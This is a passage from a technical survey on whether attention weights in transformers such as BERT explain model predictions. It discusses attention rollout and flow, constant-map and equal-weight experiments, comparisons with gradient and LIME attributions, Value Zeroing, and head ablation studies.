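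The rest comes mostly from nearby words. The closest neighbours contributed most at every depth, although tokens more than ten positions away contributed more in later layers than in earlier ones. [CLS] instead draws mainly on the tokens around the [SEP] between the two sentences, possibly because BERT was trained to judge whether one sentence follows another. In one example about a company's business strategy, the vector for "fit" in the last layers drew on its object, "strategy", and on the word with the same meaning in the second sentence. A late-layer weight on the position of "fit" is therefore partly a weight on "strategy".

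Kobayashi and colleagues point out that gradient estimates are also limited, because the gradient of a weighted sum of vectors with respect to one vector is that vector's coefficient, whatever the vector's length. Gradient measures can therefore miss differences in length, much as attention weights do.

### Attention rollout and attention flow

Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed two ways to trace attention back through this mixing to the input tokens. Both treat the transformer as a graph, with one node per token in each layer and attention weights on the connections. They average the heads in each layer and then account for the fact that a layer adds its input back to its output:

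$$\hat A = \tfrac{1}{2} A + \tfrac{1}{2} I.$$

Here $I$ is the identity matrix, which connects each token to itself. Attention rollout multiplies these matrices across the layers, $R = \hat A_L \cdots \hat A_2 \hat A_1$. Each entry of $R$ is the sum of the weights of all paths from an input token to a top-layer position, where a path's weight is the product of the weights along it.

Attention flow treats the weights as pipe capacities, so a single path can carry only as much as its smallest weight allows. It then computes the most that could flow between a top-layer position and an input token.

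Suppose a model has two layers, and both have the attention map used earlier for "not very good", in which "good" gives weights of 0.67, 0.09 and 0.24 to the three words. For "not", rollout gives

$$0.335 \times 0.79 + 0.045 \times 0.105 + 0.62 \times 0.335 \approx 0.48,$$

where the first factor in each product comes from the second layer. Flow takes the smaller number in each product instead, which gives $0.335 + 0.045 + 0.335 \approx 0.72$.

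| Attention from "good" | "not" | "very" | "good" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second-layer weights | 0.67 | 0.09 | 0.24 |
| Rollout | 0.48 | 0.09 | 0.43 |
| Flow | 0.72 | 0.20 | 0.77 |

Flow values don't have to sum to 1. Rollout and flow start from the same maps, but rollout ranks "not" as the most important word, while flow ranks "good" first.

Abnar and Zuidema tested both on a six-layer encoder that predicts whether the next verb in a sentence is singular or plural. They replaced one token at a time with an "unknown" token, recorded the change in the prediction, and compared this with the attention from [CLS]. The table shows mean rank correlations over 2,000 sentences.

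| Attention from [CLS] | Layer 1 | Layer 3 | Layer 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw weights | 0.69 | −0.11 | 0.29 |
| Rollout | 0.32 | 0.51 | 0.71 |
| Flow | 0.32 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

In the top layer, both methods do much better than raw weights. But the first layer's raw weights do about as well as rollout through the whole network. One would expect this if mixing makes later weights misleading, because the first layer's weights are the only ones here that multiply vectors without any context. All these correlations vary widely between sentences, with standard deviations of about 0.2 to 0.5.

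The advantage of rollout and flow over raw weights almost disappeared in a pre-trained model. On 100 sentences from SST-2, Abnar and Zuidema compared the top-layer attention of DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, with gradients. The correlations were 0.09 for raw weights, 0.13 for rollout and 0.14 for flow.

Both methods use a factor of one half, which assumes that attention and the token's own vector always contribute equally, and both ignore value vectors. Leaving these out can cause large errors in models with attention sinks. Suppose every token in a left-to-right model puts 0.9 of its attention on the first token in each of six layers. After the correction, 0.45 goes to the first token and 0.55 stays with the others. Rollout then attributes $1 - 0.55^6 \approx 97\%$ of a top-layer vector to the first token, even if that token's value vectors are close to zero and it has contributed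 almost nothing.

Abnar and Zuidema developed attention rollout and attention flow for encoders, and warn that both favour early tokens in left-to-right models unless one corrects for how many tokens each position can attend to. *AtMan* (2023) introduces a rival method and compares it with a version of rollout adapted to models that generate text. On the question-answering dataset SQuAD, rollout reached a mean average precision of 23.1 in finding the relevant text, compared with 73.7 for the new method. On images, rollout put most of its weight on the last two patches, perhaps because of the left-to-right restriction. *AtMan* rejects attention flow because it requires too much computation for large models. Abnar and Zuidema estimate that this computation grows with the fourth power of the number of tokens, so a text ten times as long takes ten thousand times as much.

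*Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) still uses rollout, but only to describe how attention could pass information between inputs, not how the hidden vectors actually change.

### How far the mathematics goes

An attention weight has no fixed meaning without the value vector it multiplies and some account of what the hidden vectors contain. The weights can still be informative on average. Within one row, they can differ by a factor of a hundred, while the lengths of the transformed vectors in a typical BERT head mostly stay within about a fifth of their mean. For two ordinary words in the same head, the one with a much larger weight will therefore usually contribute more to that head's output. In the first layer, this comparison is close to one between the words themselves, but in later layers it only compares positions.

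## How far attention weights explain the predictions of contextual transformers

An attention map can help explain a prediction only if the prediction depends on the map. In several of the recurrent classifiers that Wiegreffe and Pinter tested, equal weights worked almost as well as learned ones. A transformer may depend more heavily on attention, since its tokens have no other way to exchange information, but it could do so without needing a new map for every text. For example, a head that always attends to the previous token could use the same map each time.

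### Replacing attention maps with constants

Hassid, Peng and colleagues (2022), in *How Much Does Attention Actually Attend?*, tested this by giving each head a single fixed map. They ran the model on a set $D$ of unlabelled texts and averaged the maps that head $h$ produced:

$$C^h = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{i=1}^{|D|} A_i^h$$

Each entry is averaged separately, so the constant weight from position 5 to position 4 is the mean of that weight over the texts, whichever words are in those positions. Many heads attend to the markers, so Hassid and colleagues also moved the final [SEP] to the last position of every input to keep it in the same column.

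A model with constant attention maps is still contextual, because it mixes each token's vector with others, but the proportions no longer depend on the words. A heat map from such a model would shade the same positions in every text, so it couldn't show which words led to a particular prediction.

The experiment covered BERT and two later encoders of similar design, RoBERTa and DeBERTa, each in a base size (12 layers of 12 heads) and a large size (24 layers of 16 heads). Hassid and colleagues froze the models and trained a small classifier on the vectors from all layers. The six tasks were grammatical acceptability (CoLA), paraphrase (MRPC), sentiment (SST-2), entailment (MNLI), finding names, and tagging parts of speech. With constant attention maps in every head, performance fell by an average of 8% relative to the original models.

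The results differ widely between tasks, which the average doesn't show. The table gives the results for RoBERTa-base. In the last column, each token attends only to itself, which removes all context. The CoLA score is a correlation coefficient, on which guessing scores 0, and the other scores are accuracy or F1.

| Task | Original maps | Constant maps | No context |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA | 0.47 | 0.31 | 0.04 |
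| MRPC | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.80 |
| SST-2 | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.80 |
| MNLI | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.63 |
| Names | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.55 |
| Parts of speech | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.87 |

Constant attention maps don't lower the score on part-of-speech tagging, but they lower the CoLA score by 34%. Hassid and colleagues report a loss of at most 20% across tasks, which fits the CoLA result only if they mean points on the scale rather than a share of the score. The small loss on MRPC is not very informative, since some models with constant maps barely do better than always giving the more common answer.

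The last column helps show how much of the benefit of context requires attention maps made for the specific text. Constant maps recover 34 of the 37 points that context adds for finding names, 7 of 11 for sentiment, and only 6 of 15 for entailment. These shares are rough, because RoBERTa never learned to work without context, and a model trained without it might score higher than RoBERTa does in the last column.

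The constant maps still contain a good deal that the heads learned. A simple fixed pattern in which weight falls with distance scored only 0.77 for names and 0.79 for sentiment. On the other tasks, averages from the MNLI texts worked about as well as averages from each task's own texts. About 90% of the constant maps had a diagonal pattern, with much of the attention on the token itself or its neighbours, and about 40% put most of their weight on the markers.

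Hassid and colleagues also replaced only some of the maps. To choose them, they trained a number $\lambda^h$ between 0 and 1 for each head, which mixes the head's own map with the constant one:

$$B^h = \lambda^h A^h + (1-\lambda^h)\, C^h$$

They then went back to unmixed maps and replaced the ones belonging to the heads that had the smallest $\lambda^h$. Replacing the maps of half the heads rarely caused a major loss, and it sometimes improved the results slightly. So in about half the heads of these models, the heat-map can vary from text to text without helping the classifier much.

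Models with higher original scores tended to have larger relative losses. DeBERTa had the highest original scores and BERT the lowest. The average loss over the six tasks was about 9% for RoBERTa-base and 12% for RoBERTa-large. Six models are too few to establish a trend, but the pattern is a good reason not to apply the 8% figure to today's much stronger models.

Performance also fell more when the models had to predict missing words, their pre-training task. Log perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts text, rose by 1 to 1.5, but by only 0.44 in ELECTRA, an encoder with a different training task. Hassid and colleagues suggest that the other models had specialised in predicting missing words and so adapted poorly to a change in architecture. But ELECTRA was already much worse at this task, so it had less performance to lose. Predicting a word may simply require more text-specific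 attention than classifying a sentence.

Hassid and colleagues conclude that explanations from attention maps might not be crucial to a model's success. Their experiment can't show that the original model ignored its maps, because they trained a separate classifier for each version of the model, which could adapt to the altered vectors. Two versions with similar accuracy may also disagree on individual texts.

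### Equal weights in one layer of BERT

A smaller intervention is to replace the learned attention weights with equal weights in one layer at a time. Toneva and Wehbe (2019) did this to BERT-base in *Interpreting and improving natural-language processing (in machines) with natural language-processing*, and measured how well its vectors predicted the brain activity of eight people reading a chapter of a Harry Potter novel. To their surprise, equal weights in the first six layers improved the predictions for contexts of up to 25 words. In the deeper layers, except the last, equal weights made the predictions worse.

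They then gave the altered models 13 kinds of sentence in which BERT has to choose between singular and plural, as in "the game that the guard hates is bad". They report that the altered models did significantly better on 8 of the 13. This count uses the best altered model for each kind of sentence, and no single change worked that well. Equal weights in layer 6 raised accuracy on seven kinds and lowered it on four, while in layer 1 they raised it on four and lowered it on seven. Equal weights in layer 2 raised accuracy on agreement across a prepositional phrase from 0.85 to 0.93, but lowered it from 0.79 to 0.72 inside an object relative clause without "that".

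Toneva and Wehbe also replaced the layer's value matrix with the identity matrix, so one can't attribute these changes to the weights alone. Still, BERT evidently works without any of the learned attention in one early layer, usually losing a few points at most. A heat map from such a layer could look very informative even though the model can do almost as well without the attention it shows.

### Agreement with other measures of importance

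Even where a model does need its maps, the weights may not identify the words that matter. Jain and Wallace tested this in recurrent models by comparing attention with gradients and leave-one-out scores. Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2022), in *A Song of (Dis)agreement*, extended the comparison to a transformer and to five newer methods of feature attribution:

- LIME masks random sets of words and fits a simple linear model to the resulting predictions.
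- Integrated Gradients adds up the gradients along a path from a blank input to the actual text.
- DeepLIFT compares the activations inside the network with those for a reference input.
- Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP approximate the same theoretical way of dividing a prediction among the words. Grad-SHAP builds on Integrated Gradients, and Deep-SHAP builds on DeepLIFT.

Neely and colleagues used DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, and a BiLSTM with one attention layer. They took the raw attention weights from the BiLSTM but used attention rollout from the last layer's [CLS] token for DistilBERT, so their results for the transformer don't concern the weights of any single head. They trained each model three times on each of five datasets and explained its predictions for 500 test texts.

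The table gives Kendall's τ, with the values for attention averaged over the five methods. For comparison, it includes the agreement between Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT.

| Dataset | BiLSTM: attention and the five methods | BiLSTM: Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT | DistilBERT: rollout and the five methods | DistilBERT: Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (sentiment) | 0.13 | 0.87 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
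| IMDb (sentiment) | 0.22 | 0.73 | 0.19 | 0.14 |
| MNLI (entailment) | 0.24 | 0.50 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| SNLI (entailment) | 0.27 | 0.25 | 0.17 | 0.10 |
| Quora (duplicate questions) | 0.05 | 0.29 | 0.14 | 0.06 |

For the BiLSTM on sentiment, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT rank the words in much the same way, but attention ranks them differently. In DistilBERT, attention agrees with the other methods no better, but most of them hardly agree with one another either. On every dataset, rollout matches the five methods at least as well as Integrated Gradients matches DeepLIFT. Even the two versions of SHAP, which are meant to estimate the same quantity, have a τ of only 0.04 on SST-2.

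Neely and colleagues argue that researchers should stop using rank correlation to judge attention. If the standard methods disagree with one another, attention's weak agreement with them isn't evidence against it. High agreement wouldn't show that attention is faithful either, since two methods can share the same error. Rank correlation also exaggerates some differences. For the sentence "technically, the film is about as interesting as an insurance commercial", nearly all the methods highlight "technically", yet the average rank correlation (τ) between them is 0.01 because they order the remaining words differently.

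The argument is convincing for DistilBERT. It is weaker for the BiLSTM on sentiment, where the other methods agree with each other and their disagreement with attention needs an explanation. Neely and colleagues recommend instead checking whether explanations match human intuition for the task. But that would test plausibility, and a plausible explanation can still be wrong about the model.

### Value Zeroing

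A more direct test changes something in the model and measures the effect. *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* (2023) introduces a method of this kind, called Value Zeroing. To measure how much token $i$ draws on token $j$ in a given layer, one sets the value vectors of $j$ to zero in all heads and leaves the queries, keys and attention weights as they were. One then computes the layer's new output for token $i$, written $\tilde x_i^{\neg j}$, and compares it with the original output:

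$$C_{ij} = 1 - \cos\!\big(\tilde x_i^{\neg j},\ \tilde x_i\big)$$

Value Zeroing removes only what token $j$ contributes and leaves the attention weights unchanged, whereas deleting the token from the input would also change the softmax and give the other tokens new weights. Because it compares the outputs of the whole layer, it also accounts for the residual connection, the normalisation and the feed-forward network, which value-vector lengths leave out.

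Suppose a masked word has the vector (0, 1). Its attention weights are 0.9 on a marker with the value vector (0, 0) and 0.1 on "pictures", which has the value vector (10, 0). If the layer only adds the weighted values to the word's own vector, the output is (1, 1). Zeroing the marker changes nothing, so its score is 0. Zeroing "pictures" changes the output to (0, 1), a score of 0.29, so "pictures" accounts for the entire effect even though it has a ninth of the marker's weight.

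The study tested the method on sentences in which one word, the cue, determines the correct answer. In "The pictures of Martha [MASK] not disgust Anne", only "pictures" shows that the missing word is "do" and not "does". BERT predicts the correct word in 96% of such sentences, and in 99% after fine-tuning. It can't do this reliably without information from the cue, so a good measure should give the cue a high score.

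Raw attention did worse than random scores at identifying the cue, while Value Zeroing gave the cue more importance than the other measures of mixing did. The result for raw attention is harder to interpret in the later layers, where other positions may already contain the information about number. The masked word could then get that information without attending to the position of "pictures", so a low weight on that position could be accurate but still understate the word's influence.

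To test faithfulness, the study blanked out each word in turn and recorded how far the probability of the correct answer fell. It then combined the layers by rollout and compared the scores from each method with these changes. The table shows some of the rank correlations.

| Measure | BERT | BERT after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Random scores | −0.01 | 0.00 |
| Attention weights | −0.10 | −0.07 |
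| Lengths of the weighted value vectors | 0.19 | 0.14 |
| Value Zeroing | 0.26 | 0.31 |

Including the value vectors therefore turns a slightly negative correlation into a positive one. But even Value Zeroing only weakly predicts the effect of removing a word. Rollout may be part of the reason, since it multiplies the layers together as if their effects simply combined. Blanking out a word also creates an unusual input, so the changes in probability are an imperfect standard.

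Abnar and Zuidema found a correlation of 0.71 between rollout and a similar test of number agreement. They had trained a small encoder only for that task, whereas BERT learned to predict missing words of every kind. In one example from the Value Zeroing study, the attention-based measures concentrated on [CLS], although the answer depended almost entirely on "pictures". The same way of interpreting attention can evidently work in one transformer and fail in another, even on closely related tasks.

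### What attention omits in a one-layer model

In a pre-trained model, it is difficult to tell which omission causes the problem. Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2024), in *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability*, analysed a transformer small enough to work out the answer. It has one attention layer, no residual connections and a linear output, and it predicts from the [CLS] token. It can have several heads, but one is enough to see the main result.

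Let $s_t$ be the score that the output layer would give to the value vector of token $t$ alone. The model's output is then

$$f = \sum_t \alpha_t s_t.$$

Attention-based explanations include only the weights $\alpha_t$. Suppose three words have weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and scores of 0, 2 and −4. Multiplying each weight by its score gives contributions of 0, 0.6 and −0.8, which add up to −0.2, so the model classifies the text as negative. A heat-map of the weights would highlight the first word most, though it contributes nothing, and the third word least, though it makes the output negative. Because the weights can't be negative, the heat-map also couldn't show that the second and third words have opposite effects.

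The gradient includes the missing parts. If $z_t$ is the attention score of token $t$ and $e_t$ its embedding, the gradient that Lopardo and colleagues derive is equivalent to

$$\nabla_{e_t} f = \alpha_t\Big(\nabla_{e_t} s_t + (s_t - f)\,\nabla_{e_t} z_t\Big).$$

The term $\nabla_{e_t} s_t$ describes how a small change in the word alters its value vector and therefore its score. The rest of the expression describes how the change alters the attention weights, which matters only if the word's score differs from the output for the whole text. Jain and Wallace held the weights fixed, so their gradients omit this part. The factor $\alpha_t$ multiplies the whole expression, which helps to explain why attention and gradients correlate somewhat in simple models.

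Lopardo and colleagues also derive an approximation for LIME. For a word that occurs once, its coefficient is close to

$$\tfrac{3}{2}\big(\alpha_t s_t - \alpha'_t s'_t\big),$$

where $\alpha'_t$ and $s'_t$ are the weight and score for an "unknown" token in the word's place. If that token has a score of 0, the three words above get coefficients of 0, 0.9 and −1.2. LIME thus detects both the strength and the direction of each word's effect, although its result depends on the choice of replacement. If the unknown token contributes as much as the original word, LIME treats the word as unimportant.

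The proof for LIME assumes long texts in which no word repeats, though experiments with ordinary reviews gave similar values. The larger limitation is that the model has only one layer, so each value vector still belongs to one word. The analysis therefore leaves out the mixing of information between words, which is the main difficulty in deep transformers. In one respect this strengthens the criticism, because attention can rank the words wrongly even without mixing.

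Lopardo and colleagues conclude that gradients and perturbations give more valuable insights than attention weights. The formulas support this for the value vectors, the output layer and the direction of an effect. They don't settle whether gradients or LIME should be the standard when the two disagree.

Lopardo and colleagues also cite two studies of small transformers that give reason for caution. Wen and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on sequences of nested brackets and found that the attention in one layer could be nearly random without much loss of accuracy. Cui and colleagues (2024) found two solutions to a counting task, one with attention maps that depend on the tokens and one with maps that mostly don't.

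### Similar maps with different answers

If attention explained why a model gives one answer instead of another, the attention map should differ when the answer does. Zhao, Tang and colleagues (2026) examined this in *Beyond Attention Maps*, using models that answer questions about medical images. They used pairs of scans of the same patient, one taken with a contrast agent and one without. The scans are aligned, so each patch shows the same part of the body in both, but the contrast scan reveals details that the plain one doesn't.

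Zhao and colleagues examined questions that a model answered incorrectly from the plain scan and correctly from the enhanced one. The attention maps for the two scans were very similar for liver, brain and breast. When they trained one model on plain scans and another on enhanced scans, the average cosine similarity between the two models' maps was still 0.65. Attention maps that are nearly the same for "no lesion" and "lesion" can't explain why the answer changed.

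To find the source of the difference, they swapped either the attention weights or the value vectors of the image patches between the two runs, in all layers. The table shows the change in accuracy on liver scans, in percentage points, for two models.

| Model | What they exchanged | Plain scan, with parts from the enhanced scan | Enhanced scan, with parts from the plain scan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL | attention weights | +22.4 | −8.0 |
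| Qwen3-VL | value vectors | +37.6 | −24.9 |
| MedGemma | attention weights | +34.8 | −12.3 |
| MedGemma | value vectors | +57.8 | −32.1 |

The value vectors have the larger effect in every comparison, but the weights matter too. The size of the gap is hard to interpret because the two attention maps were already similar, so exchanging them changes the model only slightly, whereas the value vectors carry whatever differs between the images. The experiment shows where in the model the difference between these scans lies, but it doesn't show that value vectors matter more than weights in general.

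The choice of questions probably inflates the figures. Every answer from the plain scan was wrong and every answer from the enhanced scan was right, so any disturbance that changed answers could only raise accuracy on the plain scan and lower it on the enhanced one. The average probability of the correct answer always moved by less than six points, which suggests many answers were narrowly decided. Adding noise to the attention weights reduced the benefit of the enhanced value vectors, so disturbance alone is unlikely to explain that benefit. Value vectors from another patient's scan would be a better control.

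### Maps that look meaningful after shuffling

People often trust attention maps because the patterns seem to make linguistic sense. In *LLMs Explain't*, Abdelhalim, Edinger and colleagues (2026) set out to use such patterns to study abstraction, for example by looking for heads that connect "Labradoodle" with "dog". They collected maps from all layers and heads for short sentences and simple prompts, then checked two assumptions of this approach, that each position still represents its original token and that attention shows how information flows.

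Abdelhalim and colleagues report that by the middle layers, a position's hidden vector was much less similar to the token's original embedding. After they shuffled the token embeddings, added noise to the attention scores and swapped positions, the attention maps still appeared linguistically structured. They conclude that one can't treat attention patterns as stable relations between words.

The paper doesn't give numbers or sample sizes for the attention experiments or list the models, so it is hard to tell how strong either effect was. A token's identity can also remain recoverable even when similarity to the embedding is low. Using a trained linear map, Brunner and colleagues recovered the right token from BERT's last layer 93% of the time.

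The shuffling test is a useful warning about visual inspection, because diagonal patterns and attention sinks survive when the words no longer make sense, and a viewer can easily find a few links that look grammatical. But the description of the shuffled maps as "appeared structured" is also a judgement by eye. A numerical test with a control can detect a difference that may not be obvious in a picture. When Clark and colleagues measured how well attention maps predict grammatical relations, maps from a randomly initialised BERT did far worse than those from the trained one.

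### Intervening on heads

Researchers can also change a head and record what happens, rather than rely on how its attention looks. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026) reviews several versions of this method. Zero ablation sets the head's output to zero. Mean ablation replaces it with an average over many texts, which is less likely to produce activations that never occur in normal use. Learned pruning trains a switch for each head and rewards the model for turning heads off.

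Zero and mean ablation test more than Hassid and colleagues' constant maps do, because they remove everything text-specific that a head contributes. A head with a constant map still passes on value vectors from the current text, in fixed proportions. If predictions hold up when a head's map is made constant but get worse when the head is ablated, the information it passes on matters more than how its attention varies.

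According to Kadem and Zheng, ablation studies found that some heads have specialised functions, but that one can remove most heads without a catastrophic loss of performance. But a small effect doesn't prove that a head was unused. If two heads do the same job, removing either one may change nothing, even though removing both causes a failure. Later layers can also compensate for a missing head. Kadem and Zheng argue that ablation gives stronger evidence than visualisation, and see attention maps mainly as a source of hypotheses.

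This evidence concerns the head's whole output, which combines attention weights with value vectors. Showing that a head is necessary for a prediction doesn't show that the token it weights most heavily caused the prediction. Testing that requires intervening on a single position, as Value Zeroing does, and then measuring the effect on the prediction.

### General behaviour and single predictions

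Some of the best evidence for attention concerns what a head usually does. Clark and colleagues' direct-object head finds the right verb in 86.8% of cases, which is true of BERT whether or not the head influences any given answer. Lopardo and colleagues cite similar findings for GPT-2 by Vig and Belinkov (2019), as well as Galassi and colleagues (2020), who say that attention's focus on syntax makes it suitable for global explanation, that is, explaining the model's behaviour across many inputs.

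Statistics over many sentences can support a claim of this kind even if individual maps are unreliable, because they average out accidental patterns and can be compared with simple rules or an untrained network. Ablation can then show whether the model needs the head. For example, when Elhelo and Geva removed the country-to-capital heads, the model could no longer name capitals, although they had identified those heads from the heads' parameters and not from their attention maps.

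A claim about one prediction requires more evidence. The claim that BERT predicted "do" because it attended to "pictures" is true only if the head's output affects the prediction in this sentence, the value vector at "pictures" contributes to that output, and the vector contains the information that the word is plural. The attention weight doesn't show that any of these conditions is met. Even a highly accurate head may be redundant in a given sentence, and the direct-object head attends to the wrong word for about one object in eight.

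The case for attention as an explanation is stronger in tasks that require context. Hassid and colleagues found that constant attention maps hurt performance most on grammatical acceptability and entailment, so text-specific attention clearly helps the model there. But the answer in these tasks often depends on how words relate. Each entry in an attention map concerns a pair of tokens, and a heat-map with one number per word discards the pairing. In "not very good", for example, the important fact may be that "good" attends to "not", which the heat-map wouldn't show.

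Wiegreffe and Pinter's defence, that attention can be one explanation among several, also fits some of the later evidence. Neely and colleagues found that the established methods do not agree on a single ranking of words for DistilBERT, and they doubt that one ideal ranking exists. Two different explanations can both be accurate if they describe different things. The weights show exactly how a head combined its value vectors for a given text, and in that narrow sense they are faithful. That does not explain why the model called one scan healthy and the other diseased, since Zhao and colleagues' maps are nearly the same for both.
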